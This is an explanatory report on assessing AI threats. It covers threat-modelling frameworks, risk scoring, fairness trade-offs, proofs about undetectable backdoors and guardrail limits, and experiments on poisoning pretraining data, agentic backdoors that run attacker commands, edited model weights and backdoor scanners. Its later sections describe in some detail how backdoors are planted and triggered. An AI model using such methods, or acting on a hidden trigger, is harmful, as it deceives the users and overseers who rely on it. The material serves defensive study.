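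A team needs a description of its project and a few hours to go through the cards and discuss which threats apply. At the welfare office, this would bring up unequal errors on the first afternoon. However, the method is imprecise. *PriMod4AI* (2026) criticised the 86-card version because its questions neither followed the lifecycle nor connected threats to parts of the system. Barberá describes version 2.0 as lifecycle-based, which answers the first criticism. But a team that picks a card about discrimination still has to work out whether the cause lies in the old investigation results, the scoring or the investigators' habits.

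A hazard taxonomy sorts possible causes of harm so that a team knows when to deal with each one and who should do it. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 hazards, from wrong labels to lack of explainability. It classifies each by lifecycle stage and by whether it affects the AI software or the wider setting where people use it. It also separates technical hazards, which a team can measure, from procedural ones, such as poor documentation, and socio-technical ones, such as discrimination. At every stage, the team selects the relevant hazards, sets a limit for each, and keeps working until the system meets the limits or the team concludes that it cannot.

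Schnitzer and colleagues tested this on a system that detects dangerous faults in power grids. The test was a simulation based on four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. The researchers dismissed discrimination as irrelevant because the system uses only voltage and current readings. They did so too quickly, because they also observed that the system might work less well in places with a different climate. If the detector misses more faults in one district, its residents face a higher risk of fire, whatever data the system uses.

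### From design to retirement

All these methods work better when several people take part. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes a STRIDE session in which a security engineer led the discussion, a solution architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified weaknesses in the model. The welfare office would need at least a caseworker who knows how claims go wrong and someone from an advice centre who can speak for claimants, in addition to those three. The office also needs one person at each stage who is accountable for the result.

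**Design.** The assets are still mostly plans: the requirements, the choice of data and the hosting contract. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend asking at this point whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. The office might decide that a score alone must never stop a payment.

The technical threat is that the hosting company protects its administrator accounts with only a password. The physical threat is that the plan puts the servers and their only backup in the same basement. The AI-specific threat is the plan to retrain the model every month on investigators' latest findings without review, which would give a dishonest employee a lasting way to influence it. The social threat is that, if investigators used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, most of the fraud in the data will come from there, and the model will send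 them back. The head of benefits is responsible, as the person who can still cancel the project.

During development and training, the assets are the claim records, the investigation results and the model. An intruder with a stolen password could copy the records (technical), or a contractor could leave an unencrypted laptop on a train (physical). The AI-specific threat, identified using STRIDE-AI, is that an employee changes some results from "fraud" to "no fraud" so that the model learns to classify similar claims as legitimate.

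The social threat is that the records include few people with irregular incomes, so the model makes more mistakes about them. Following Schnitzer and colleagues, the team would choose a measure, such as the share of honest claimants flagged in each group, and set a limit on the difference between groups before looking at the results. The lead data scientist is responsible, but an investigator should help, because "no fraud" in an old file may mean only that someone ran out of time to investigate.

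**Deployment.** The office now has a working model, a connection to its claims system and a set of instructions for investigators. A configuration error might let every employee look up every claimant's score (technical). A badly placed screen might show the scores to visitors at the public counter (physical). Someone could replace the approved model file with an altered one (AI-specific).

The social threat is that investigators treat a high score as evidence of fraud instead of a reason to investigate. Schnitzer and colleagues list inadequate transparency to users as a hazard at this stage. In their power grid example, the remedy was a dashboard that shows operators the data behind each alarm. The IT manager is responsible for the installation, and the head of the fraud team is responsible for how investigators use the scores.

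During operation and maintenance, the assets also include new claims, scores and logs. The server may fail (technical). A worn scanner at one branch may blur the figures on paper forms, so the model receives the wrong incomes (physical). A fraud ring may submit many claims, note which ones escape a check, and adjust the next batch (AI-specific). A change in the rules on housing costs may make the model less accurate for tenants than for homeowners (social).

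The hazard list could mislead the office here, because Schnitzer and colleagues place discriminatory data only at the data collection stage. For this later stage, they list changes in the incoming data as a technical hazard. A team that filters the list by stage, as the method requires, would check whether accuracy had fallen but might not check which groups were affected. The person who runs the service day to day should receive monthly error rates by group and have the authority to suspend the model.

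At **retirement**, the assets are backups, the model file and old scores. A nightly job may keep copying claims to a server that nobody watches any more (technical). A backup disk may be left in a cupboard when the office moves (physical). A neighbouring town may take over the model and use it on people unlike those in the training data (AI-specific). Old scores may remain in case files and make later caseworkers suspicious of people never found to have cheated (social). The records manager is responsible and needs to take over before the project team breaks up.

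The AI-specific methods would give an assessor little help with the retirement stage. The lifecycles in STRIDE-AI and the hazard taxonomy both end with maintenance, and ThreatFinderAI relies on ENISA's 2020 lifecycle, which also has no retirement stage. Majumdar and colleagues do include retirement. STRIDE also works here if someone draws a diagram of the shutdown.

### How few trials there are

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 for *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). They narrowed 337 papers to eight that described suitable methods. By their classification, only one included a usability study. Most of the others included a case study, usually by the method's inventors.

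They then applied three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports with language models. They compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language model applications, nine of which applied to the system. ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each identified threats in four of the nine categories, and the third method, designed for AI services, did so in three. All three missed misinformation, the danger of giving a model too much freedom to act, and supply-chain weaknesses, although the company relied on models from an outside provider.

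Coverage of a list is an imperfect test, since a category may matter little in a given system. ThreatFinderAI also had a small advantage because it draws on another OWASP catalogue. Even so, three methods designed for AI did poorly, leaving the same five categories empty.

Seven of the company's developers read a report on the findings and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every question, including how much effort it would take. All three methods got their lowest ratings for identifying socio-technical threats. One developer said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The developers had not used any of the methods, however, so their ratings reflect how useful the methods seemed from the report.

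This trial and the ThreatFinderAI workshop had fourteen participants combined, and only seven of them did any threat modelling. Neither had a comparison group that worked without a method, and neither followed a system long enough to see whether the predicted threats occurred.

There seems to be no published trial of PLOT4ai. The nearest evidence concerns another card deck, for ethical risks in technology. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) reports workshops with five groups, lasting two and a half hours on average, in which participants named their main ethical risk, chose five related cards and wrote down possible safeguards. The workshops show that groups can work through such cards in an afternoon, but they don't show whether the groups pick the right risks.

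### Four threats in euros

The office cannot act on twenty threats at once, so it has to rank them. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, an older scheme. An analyst rates each threat from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as potential damage and ease of discovery, and averages the ratings. In their solar example, impersonation scored 4.0 and tampering with training data scored 4.4. If the analyst had rated impersonation two points higher on one quality, the two threats would have had the same score. Mauri and Damiani accept that DREAD is subjective and recommend it only for a quick first look.

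Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, a separate framework with the same name, calculate a risk score by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They tested the framework on one chatbot in a sandbox. After two fixes, the success rate of their attacks fell from 80% to 15%, while the risk score only halved, from 20 to 10. The scores rank threats but do not measure how much larger one risk is than another. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also acknowledge that different analysts may give different scores.

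Money avoids that problem, at least on paper. Multiplying the chance that a threat occurs in a year by its cost gives an expected yearly loss. Here are four threats to the welfare office, with invented figures:

| Threat | Chance per year | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors between groups | 0.2 | €4m | €800,000 |
| Altered training records | 0.02 | €5m | €100,000 |
| Leaked personal data | 0.05 | €2m | €100,000 |
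| Server outage | 0.5 | €60,000 | €30,000 |

The table is useful even with made-up numbers. An IT department would probably worry most about the outage, which is the most likely of the four, but it ranks last in the table. The most expensive item would not appear in an assessment that covered only security.

Now suppose that nobody knows how often people alter training records, and that the chance could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.2. The expected loss then ranges from €5,000 a year, which would rank the threat last, to €1m a year, which would rank it first. The ranking can change this much even though the office has learned nothing new about its system.

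Schneier on Security's *Security ROI* makes the same objection with the example of a company that expects an embarrassing incident to cost $20m and estimates the odds at 1 in 10,000 a year. The formula justifies spending $2,000 a year on prevention. If the finance director thinks the cost is $10m, the budget halves. If a security vendor finds a source that gives odds of 1 in 1,000, the budget grows tenfold. The budget for preventing rare and expensive events therefore depends largely on who supplies the estimate.

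### What the defenders reply

Supporters of numerical scoring accept that the inputs are often judgements, but argue that people make the same judgements without numbers, only less visibly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage does not change, reviewers can see the mistake and correct it. Numbers also help people see where they disagree. Two managers at the welfare office who both call poisoning a "medium" risk may be thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of fifty.

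To improve estimates, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend training experts to judge probabilities, using varied panels, and stating uncertainty openly. Experts can give a range and a most likely value instead of a single number. Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to show how the total loss varies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a Delphi study, a structured process for collecting expert judgements, in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers.

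These techniques show the uncertainty in a guess but don't make the guess accurate. Their output can easily look more precise than the input, as in ThreatFinderAI's simulation for the law firm. The firm guessed that it might lose customers over a data leak up to five times in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. After 100,000 simulated runs, the tool reported an expected loss of 1,822,151 francs, although the inputs were too rough for the last few digits to mean anything. Von der Assen and colleagues describe the results as annualised, but with those inputs the figure makes sense only as a total for the decade. They concede that nobody can prove such estimates correct. Touzet and colleagues also warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give too much weight to numbers that seem precise.

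The defenders' best argument is that a decision may be sound even when the ranking of threats is unreliable. Suppose the welfare office could halve the chance of altered records by having a second person approve every change to an old result, at a cost of €10,000 a year. The measure pays for itself if that chance is above 0.004, since half of 0.004 × €5m is €10,000. Most of the range from 0.001 to 0.2 is above that, so the office can go ahead without settling on a probability. It can use the same arithmetic to decide which facts are worth finding out. Altered records rank above unequal errors only if their probability exceeds 0.16, and below the outage only if it is under 0.006.

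However, the office should not just add up the four losses, because someone who alters training records may also cause unequal errors, and the total would then count the same harm twice. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for neglecting such links between events.

### A taxonomy built for scoring

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) provides a list of threats designed specifically for use in calculations like these. It groups 53 threats into nine domains, including poisoning, privacy, biases and supply chain. Each domain corresponds to types of business loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal costs and reputation. An organisation picks the relevant threats, turns each into a concrete scenario, estimates its frequency and cost, and decides how much money to hold in reserve.

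The welfare office benefits mainly because bias appears alongside poisoning and privacy, so nobody can leave out the €800,000 item by accident. An ordinary server failure has no obvious place in the nine domains, so the office would have to take it from a general IT risk list.

Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from a public database and was able to classify every one. That is evidence of coverage, although 61% of the incidents fell under "misuse", a category broad enough to include almost anything. The test does not show that anyone can estimate frequencies or costs correctly. Huwyler suspects that bias was rare in the sample because organisations seldom disclose it. If the office took its probabilities from such a database, it would underestimate bias, which ranks first in its own table of threats. The taxonomy makes the calculation more complete, but it does not narrow the range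 of 0.001 to 0.2.

### Whether harm to rights can be priced

The €4m for unequal errors covers what the office would pay in compensation, legal fees, fines and staff time to reopen cases. It leaves out the losses of a claimant who fell behind on rent during a wrongful investigation, unless she sues. Huwyler likewise distinguishes the harm to society that the AI Act addresses from an organisation's own exposure.

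If an assessment counts only the organisation's losses, a threat can rank lower because its victims are less able to complain. Suppose the people wrongly flagged are mostly recent immigrants who do not know how to complain, so the cost to the office is €100,000 instead of €4m. The expected yearly loss falls from €800,000 to €20,000, and the threat drops from first place to last, below the server outage, although just as many people suffer.

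There is still a reasonable case for using a price. Courts put sums on injuries to people's rights, and a harm without a figure may get no budget. An assessor could also include claimants' own losses, such as missed payments and debts. But some of the harm would remain hard to count. Schnitzer and colleagues note that discrimination and privacy have no uniform technical definition, so measuring them requires social judgement. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, which probably include a community's loss of trust in the welfare office.

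Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them set firm requirements for unacceptable events and use probabilities for the rest. The welfare office could do the same, using expected losses to choose between a backup server and better protection against leaks. For unequal errors, it could set a maximum difference between groups in the share of honest claimants flagged, and suspend the model whenever the difference exceeds that maximum, regardless of expected losses. Someone would still have to choose the maximum and defend it as a number of wrongly accused people, which claimants and courts can understand and challenge.

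## What mathematical proofs say about the limits of assessment

Some questions in a threat assessment have no complete answer, however skilled the assessors are. Mathematicians have proved this for certain backdoors, combinations of fairness measures, and guardrails (the rules and filters meant to stop a model from misbehaving). Each proof depends on exact definitions and assumptions, and people often apply the results to cases the proofs do not cover.

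### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which trivial details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their applications. The bank can test the model on applications it has kept back, but altered applications are so rare among ordinary ones that this test will miss the backdoor.

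Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means that the running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

If an inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a dishonest supplier can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. An inspector who found even one input on which the tampered and original models differ would have forged a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

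Full access to the model and its training data may not reveal tampering either. For two simple training methods that start from random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can tamper with only those numbers and otherwise follow the method. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If someone finds a fast solution, the proof no longer guarantees that the tampering is undetectable.

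These proofs do not show that most backdoors are hard to find. The proof for inspectors with full access covers only those two training methods, and the signature-based backdoor is not guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who can read the model's parameters. Experiments have also exposed many cruder backdoors.

Ordinary data poisoning gives an attacker less protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If those examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule too. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a bank inspecting a newly delivered model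 does not have. The theorem is also about working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

A clean test report therefore gives the bank little assurance against a skilled and dishonest supplier. The bank has to estimate the risk mainly from who trained the model, who could have tampered with it and what they would gain. It can also limit the damage, for example by having a person review large loans whatever the model recommends.

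Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking the training itself. The bank could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure. This requires considerably more computing by the supplier. It suits a bank that is only renting computing power, but not one that is paying for the supplier's expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check against. The signature-based backdoor can survive a little further training of the delivered model, so such training is not a reliable remedy.

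### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user wants 17 + 25. She picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40, which is 57, and 25 − 40, which is 85 after wrapping around at 100. Then she asks for 57 + 85 and gets 42. She never submitted the pair 17 and 25, so an error on that pair cannot affect her result. If she repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, her chance of a wrong answer falls rapidly.

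A defender can treat a model in a similar way, by querying it on random cases and calculating the answer to the real case from its outputs. This is safer than adding a little noise to the input, which researchers have also proposed, because noisy inputs stay close to the original and a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's outputs for all the cases nearby.

The calculation works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain other functions, such as shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The proofs require no assumption about the supplier's honesty, and the defender does not need to see inside the model.

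Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. Before relying on the method, the authority would have to establish that fraud follows one of these patterns, and it may well not. Even then, the cleaned answers would be accurate on average, with no guarantee for any particular return. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

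### Why fairness measures conflict

The welfare office in the earlier example could limit how much the share of honest claimants flagged for investigation differs between groups. A manager might also want a flag to be equally reliable for every group, and want the model to miss the same share of fraud in each. If the groups have different rates of fraud, an imperfect model cannot meet all three demands.

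Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The argument needs four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the model fails to flag.
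- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest claims that the model flags.

They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

It follows from the definitions. Out of *N* claims, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1−FNR). For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of honest claimants flagged. Dividing that by the total number of honest claimants, *N* × (1−*p*), gives the FPR.

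Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 claimants, with fraud rates chosen for easy arithmetic:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 (*p* = 0.5) | 200 (*p* = 0.2) |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FNR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FPR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of fraud in each. But an honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in the other group.

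The office can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To bring group A's rate down to 5% with the same PPV, the model would have to miss 80% of the fraud in that group. The office could instead raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging another 120 honest people, but half of the flags in group B would then be wrong.

Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for such models in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required the scores to be calibrated, so that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3, for example, are fraudulent. They also required honest people to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for fraudulent people.

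Let *x* be the average score of honest people and *y* that of fraudulent people, with both averages the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its fraud rate *p*, so (1−*p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x*/(1−*y*) = *p*/(1−*p*). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their fraud rates differ. In that case, the first equation can hold for both groups only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means perfect prediction.

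Improving the model is still worthwhile despite both results. If the office raised the PPV to 0.95 and cut the FNR to 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to about 4.7% and 1.2%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer honest people would face an investigation.

The results also take the fraud rates as given. If past investigations concentrated on group A's neighbourhoods, the equation would still hold for recorded fraud, but it could misrepresent how the model treats people who are actually honest.

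The office therefore has to choose its main fairness measure, ideally at the design stage, because the choice affects what data it must collect. It can calculate the PPV from the flagged claims it investigates, but the FPR and FNR also depend on how many unflagged claims are fraudulent. To estimate this, it has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, which takes money and staff. Choosing early also prevents anyone from seeing the results and then picking the measure on which the model does best. Without an agreed measure, an organisation cannot tell whether it has lost control over bias.

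### The proof behind NIST's advice

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there and lead author of its current taxonomy of attacks. In Vassilev's words, there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", meaning prompts written to get past the guardrails. NIST presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating. It advises organisations to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

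*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It builds on Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, for any checker there is a true statement that the checker cannot verify, whatever proof it receives.

The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint depends on a specific kind of statement, that every program that outputs a forbidden prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits. Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt. This program would need a fixed set of instructions plus about 20 bits to write down the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. But if the verified statement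 is true, no program that short can print that prompt. Because of this contradiction, the checker cannot verify any such statement once *n* is large enough.

The unprovable fact is therefore how long a program must be to print the prompt, which is a separate question from whether the prompt breaks the policy. Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow. For example, a simple filter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing a particular word. There are infinitely many such prompts, and a checker cannot verify how long a program some of them require, but the filter doesn't need that information. The proof also defines the forbidden prompts as ones that the policy blocks, and its search program goes through them one by one, which presupposes a way to recognise them.

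Vassilev offers a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the right decision for each one would be a perfect guardrail. Such a table would be too large for anyone to build, but incompleteness does not rule it out.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) takes up Vassilev's idea and states a similar theorem more precisely. In any fixed and reliable proof system, once *n* is large enough, no proof can establish both that an action complies with a policy and that the shortest program describing the action is longer than *n*. The theorem is correct, but the claim about program length is unprovable on its own, whether or not the action complies. Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all complex but compliant actions, but this does not follow either,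 because a verifier can often confirm compliance without measuring complexity.

There seems to be no published criticism of NIST's proof on this point, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a condition that leads to a more limited conclusion. For a language model that can produce any text, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy.

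An algorithm can check any text against a list of banned words, but it cannot always tell whether a computer program breaks a ban on programs that never stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) outlines his argument: if a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. A rule such as "do not help criminals" has a more basic problem, since it is too vague for an algorithm to decide at all.

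Computing time can be an obstacle too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters on prompts and outputs face severe computational barriers. This is a more direct argument than NIST's against relying on a separate filter.

NIST's practical advice is still sensible, because attackers keep finding new ways around guardrails. An assessor should cite it as expert judgement and should not cite the theorem as proof that every guardrail can be bypassed. If a supplier promises perfect protection, the assessor can ask for the exact policy and a proof that the guardrail enforces it.

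### What testing can still establish

As *What AI Cannot Solve* points out, such limits apply to guarantees that cover every possible input, and many individual cases remain easy. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* makes no claim about how often guardrails fail in practice, which can only be learned by measurement.

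Suppose the welfare office checks 3,000 claims, drawn at random from its normal work, for a particular fault and finds none. If the fault affected one claim in 1,000, the chance of finding no cases would be only about 5%, so the office can be fairly confident that the fault is rarer than that. This check is useful for a fault such as a scanner misreading incomes, but it provides almost no evidence about a backdoor, because the backdoor's trigger is unlikely to turn up in a random sample.

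Tests with known attacks are also informative. If an attack succeeds, the office can fix the weakness or work around it. If all of them fail, the office has ruled out those attacks under the conditions it tried, and an attacker has to find something new. The written assessment of a bought-in model can list the attacks the model withstood and its error rates on ordinary claims, and record the supplier's honesty as an assumption that the tests did not check.

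## Experiments on poisoned data, altered models and hostile inputs

Researchers measure how much poisoned text an attacker needs, and how often a hidden instruction works, by attacking models under controlled conditions and counting the successes. A proof that some backdoors escape every efficient test does not establish either quantity. The experimental results depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker see and change.

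### How much poisoned text it takes

Developers train a language model in two main steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it copied from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining is easier for an outsider to influence because anyone can publish on the web.

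Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten popular datasets and described two ways to guarantee that altered material would enter them. The contents of many of the datasets could change before a developer downloaded them, because they were not fixed files. The researchers supplied a software patch that lets a downloader check for such changes, but it cannot detect text that was already poisoned when it was first collected. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

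At the time, researchers usually measured the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a percentage is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the larger models on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

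The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues detected this by measuring perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and treated a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

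Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of data, but only 0.00016% for the largest model. If the attack's success had depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model. Adding clean text therefore protects a model much less than one would expect. Developers should also judge a filter by the number of poisoned documents it misses, because an attacker who plants 25,000 would still get 250 past a filter that removes 99% of them.

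Smaller tests showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers continued pretraining an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

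Gibberish output is a nuisance rather than a serious harm. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak private data.

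### Whether planted text gets in and lasts

Poisoned text can affect a model only if it reaches the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments planted on web pages would get that far. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. When they replaced existing comments with planted ones in archived copies, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of the surviving pages then passed a standard set of quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives a chance of about 0.13% that a randomly chosen page could carry a planted comment into the training data.

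Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million pages to plant 250 documents. They take the 250-document threshold from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain roughly a thirtieth as much text. The estimate also comes from one openly published filtering process, and real sites may block automated comments. The archived copies of pages do not include advertisement text, so poison placed there would not get in.

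The filters removed most pages for ordinary reasons such as length, language or poor quality. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes a more deliberate defence, in which a language model rewrites the text before it is used for training. When Graf and colleagues tried rewriting, it removed gibberish and repeated commands but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims, because a faithful rewrite preserves plausible falsehoods.

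The researchers also trained models on text with planted comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as two carmakers. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the company the attacker favoured 52.5% of the time. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, this rose to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for a clean one. More of the effect remained in the smallest models, at about 40%.

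Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relation to size with a more dangerous backdoor. They built agents that run commands on a user's computer, poisoning only the pretraining text and keeping all the later training clean. The backdoor made an agent run the attacker's command when it met a trigger. The table gives the share of test prompts on which this happened at least once in 32 tries, after all the clean training:

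| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command. They also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

These percentages count success over 32 tries, so they overstate the risk from a single encounter. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 48%. The dose was also large, since 0.1% of the text amounted to about half a million documents from the attacker. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 it worked on 0.8%, but these figures come from single runs, so the difference is probably noise. The finding that 250 documents are enough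 for a gibberish backdoor clearly does not carry over to every kind of backdoor.

Clean post-training mostly erased the preference for a carmaker but not the hidden command. Hu and colleagues suggest that such training can teach an agent to use tools without ever correcting the planted rule. The preference between two well-known companies may fade because the model has read so much else about them. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish why the results differ.

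Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, by limiting its access, allowing only listed commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. This does not require knowing the trigger, although they did not measure how much it would help.

### Altered models and backdoor scanners

Someone who can edit a finished model can plant false information in it without poisoning its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that retested the model's overall accuracy could therefore miss the change. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash with that of the approved version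 would reveal a later change, but not one that the supplier made before delivery.

Removing a backdoor is also difficult. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods on backdoored models, and none removed the hidden behaviour. Researchers have therefore built scanners that look for signs of a backdoor before anyone uses the model.

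Microsoft designed its scanner around three such signs. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, the model tends to repeat the text used to plant the backdoor, and part of a trigger is often enough to activate it. The scanner prompts the model to generate text and ranks suspicious phrases in it. *EntropyScan* (2026) measures how models that process both images and text distribute their attention over an image. Two other approaches examine how fine-tuning changed a model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies a statistical test to the changes, and in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of them.

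| Scanner | Backdoored models missed | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, as reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | 5 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *EntropyScan* | 2.7% of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | None in a run of 50 suspect models | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 7 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

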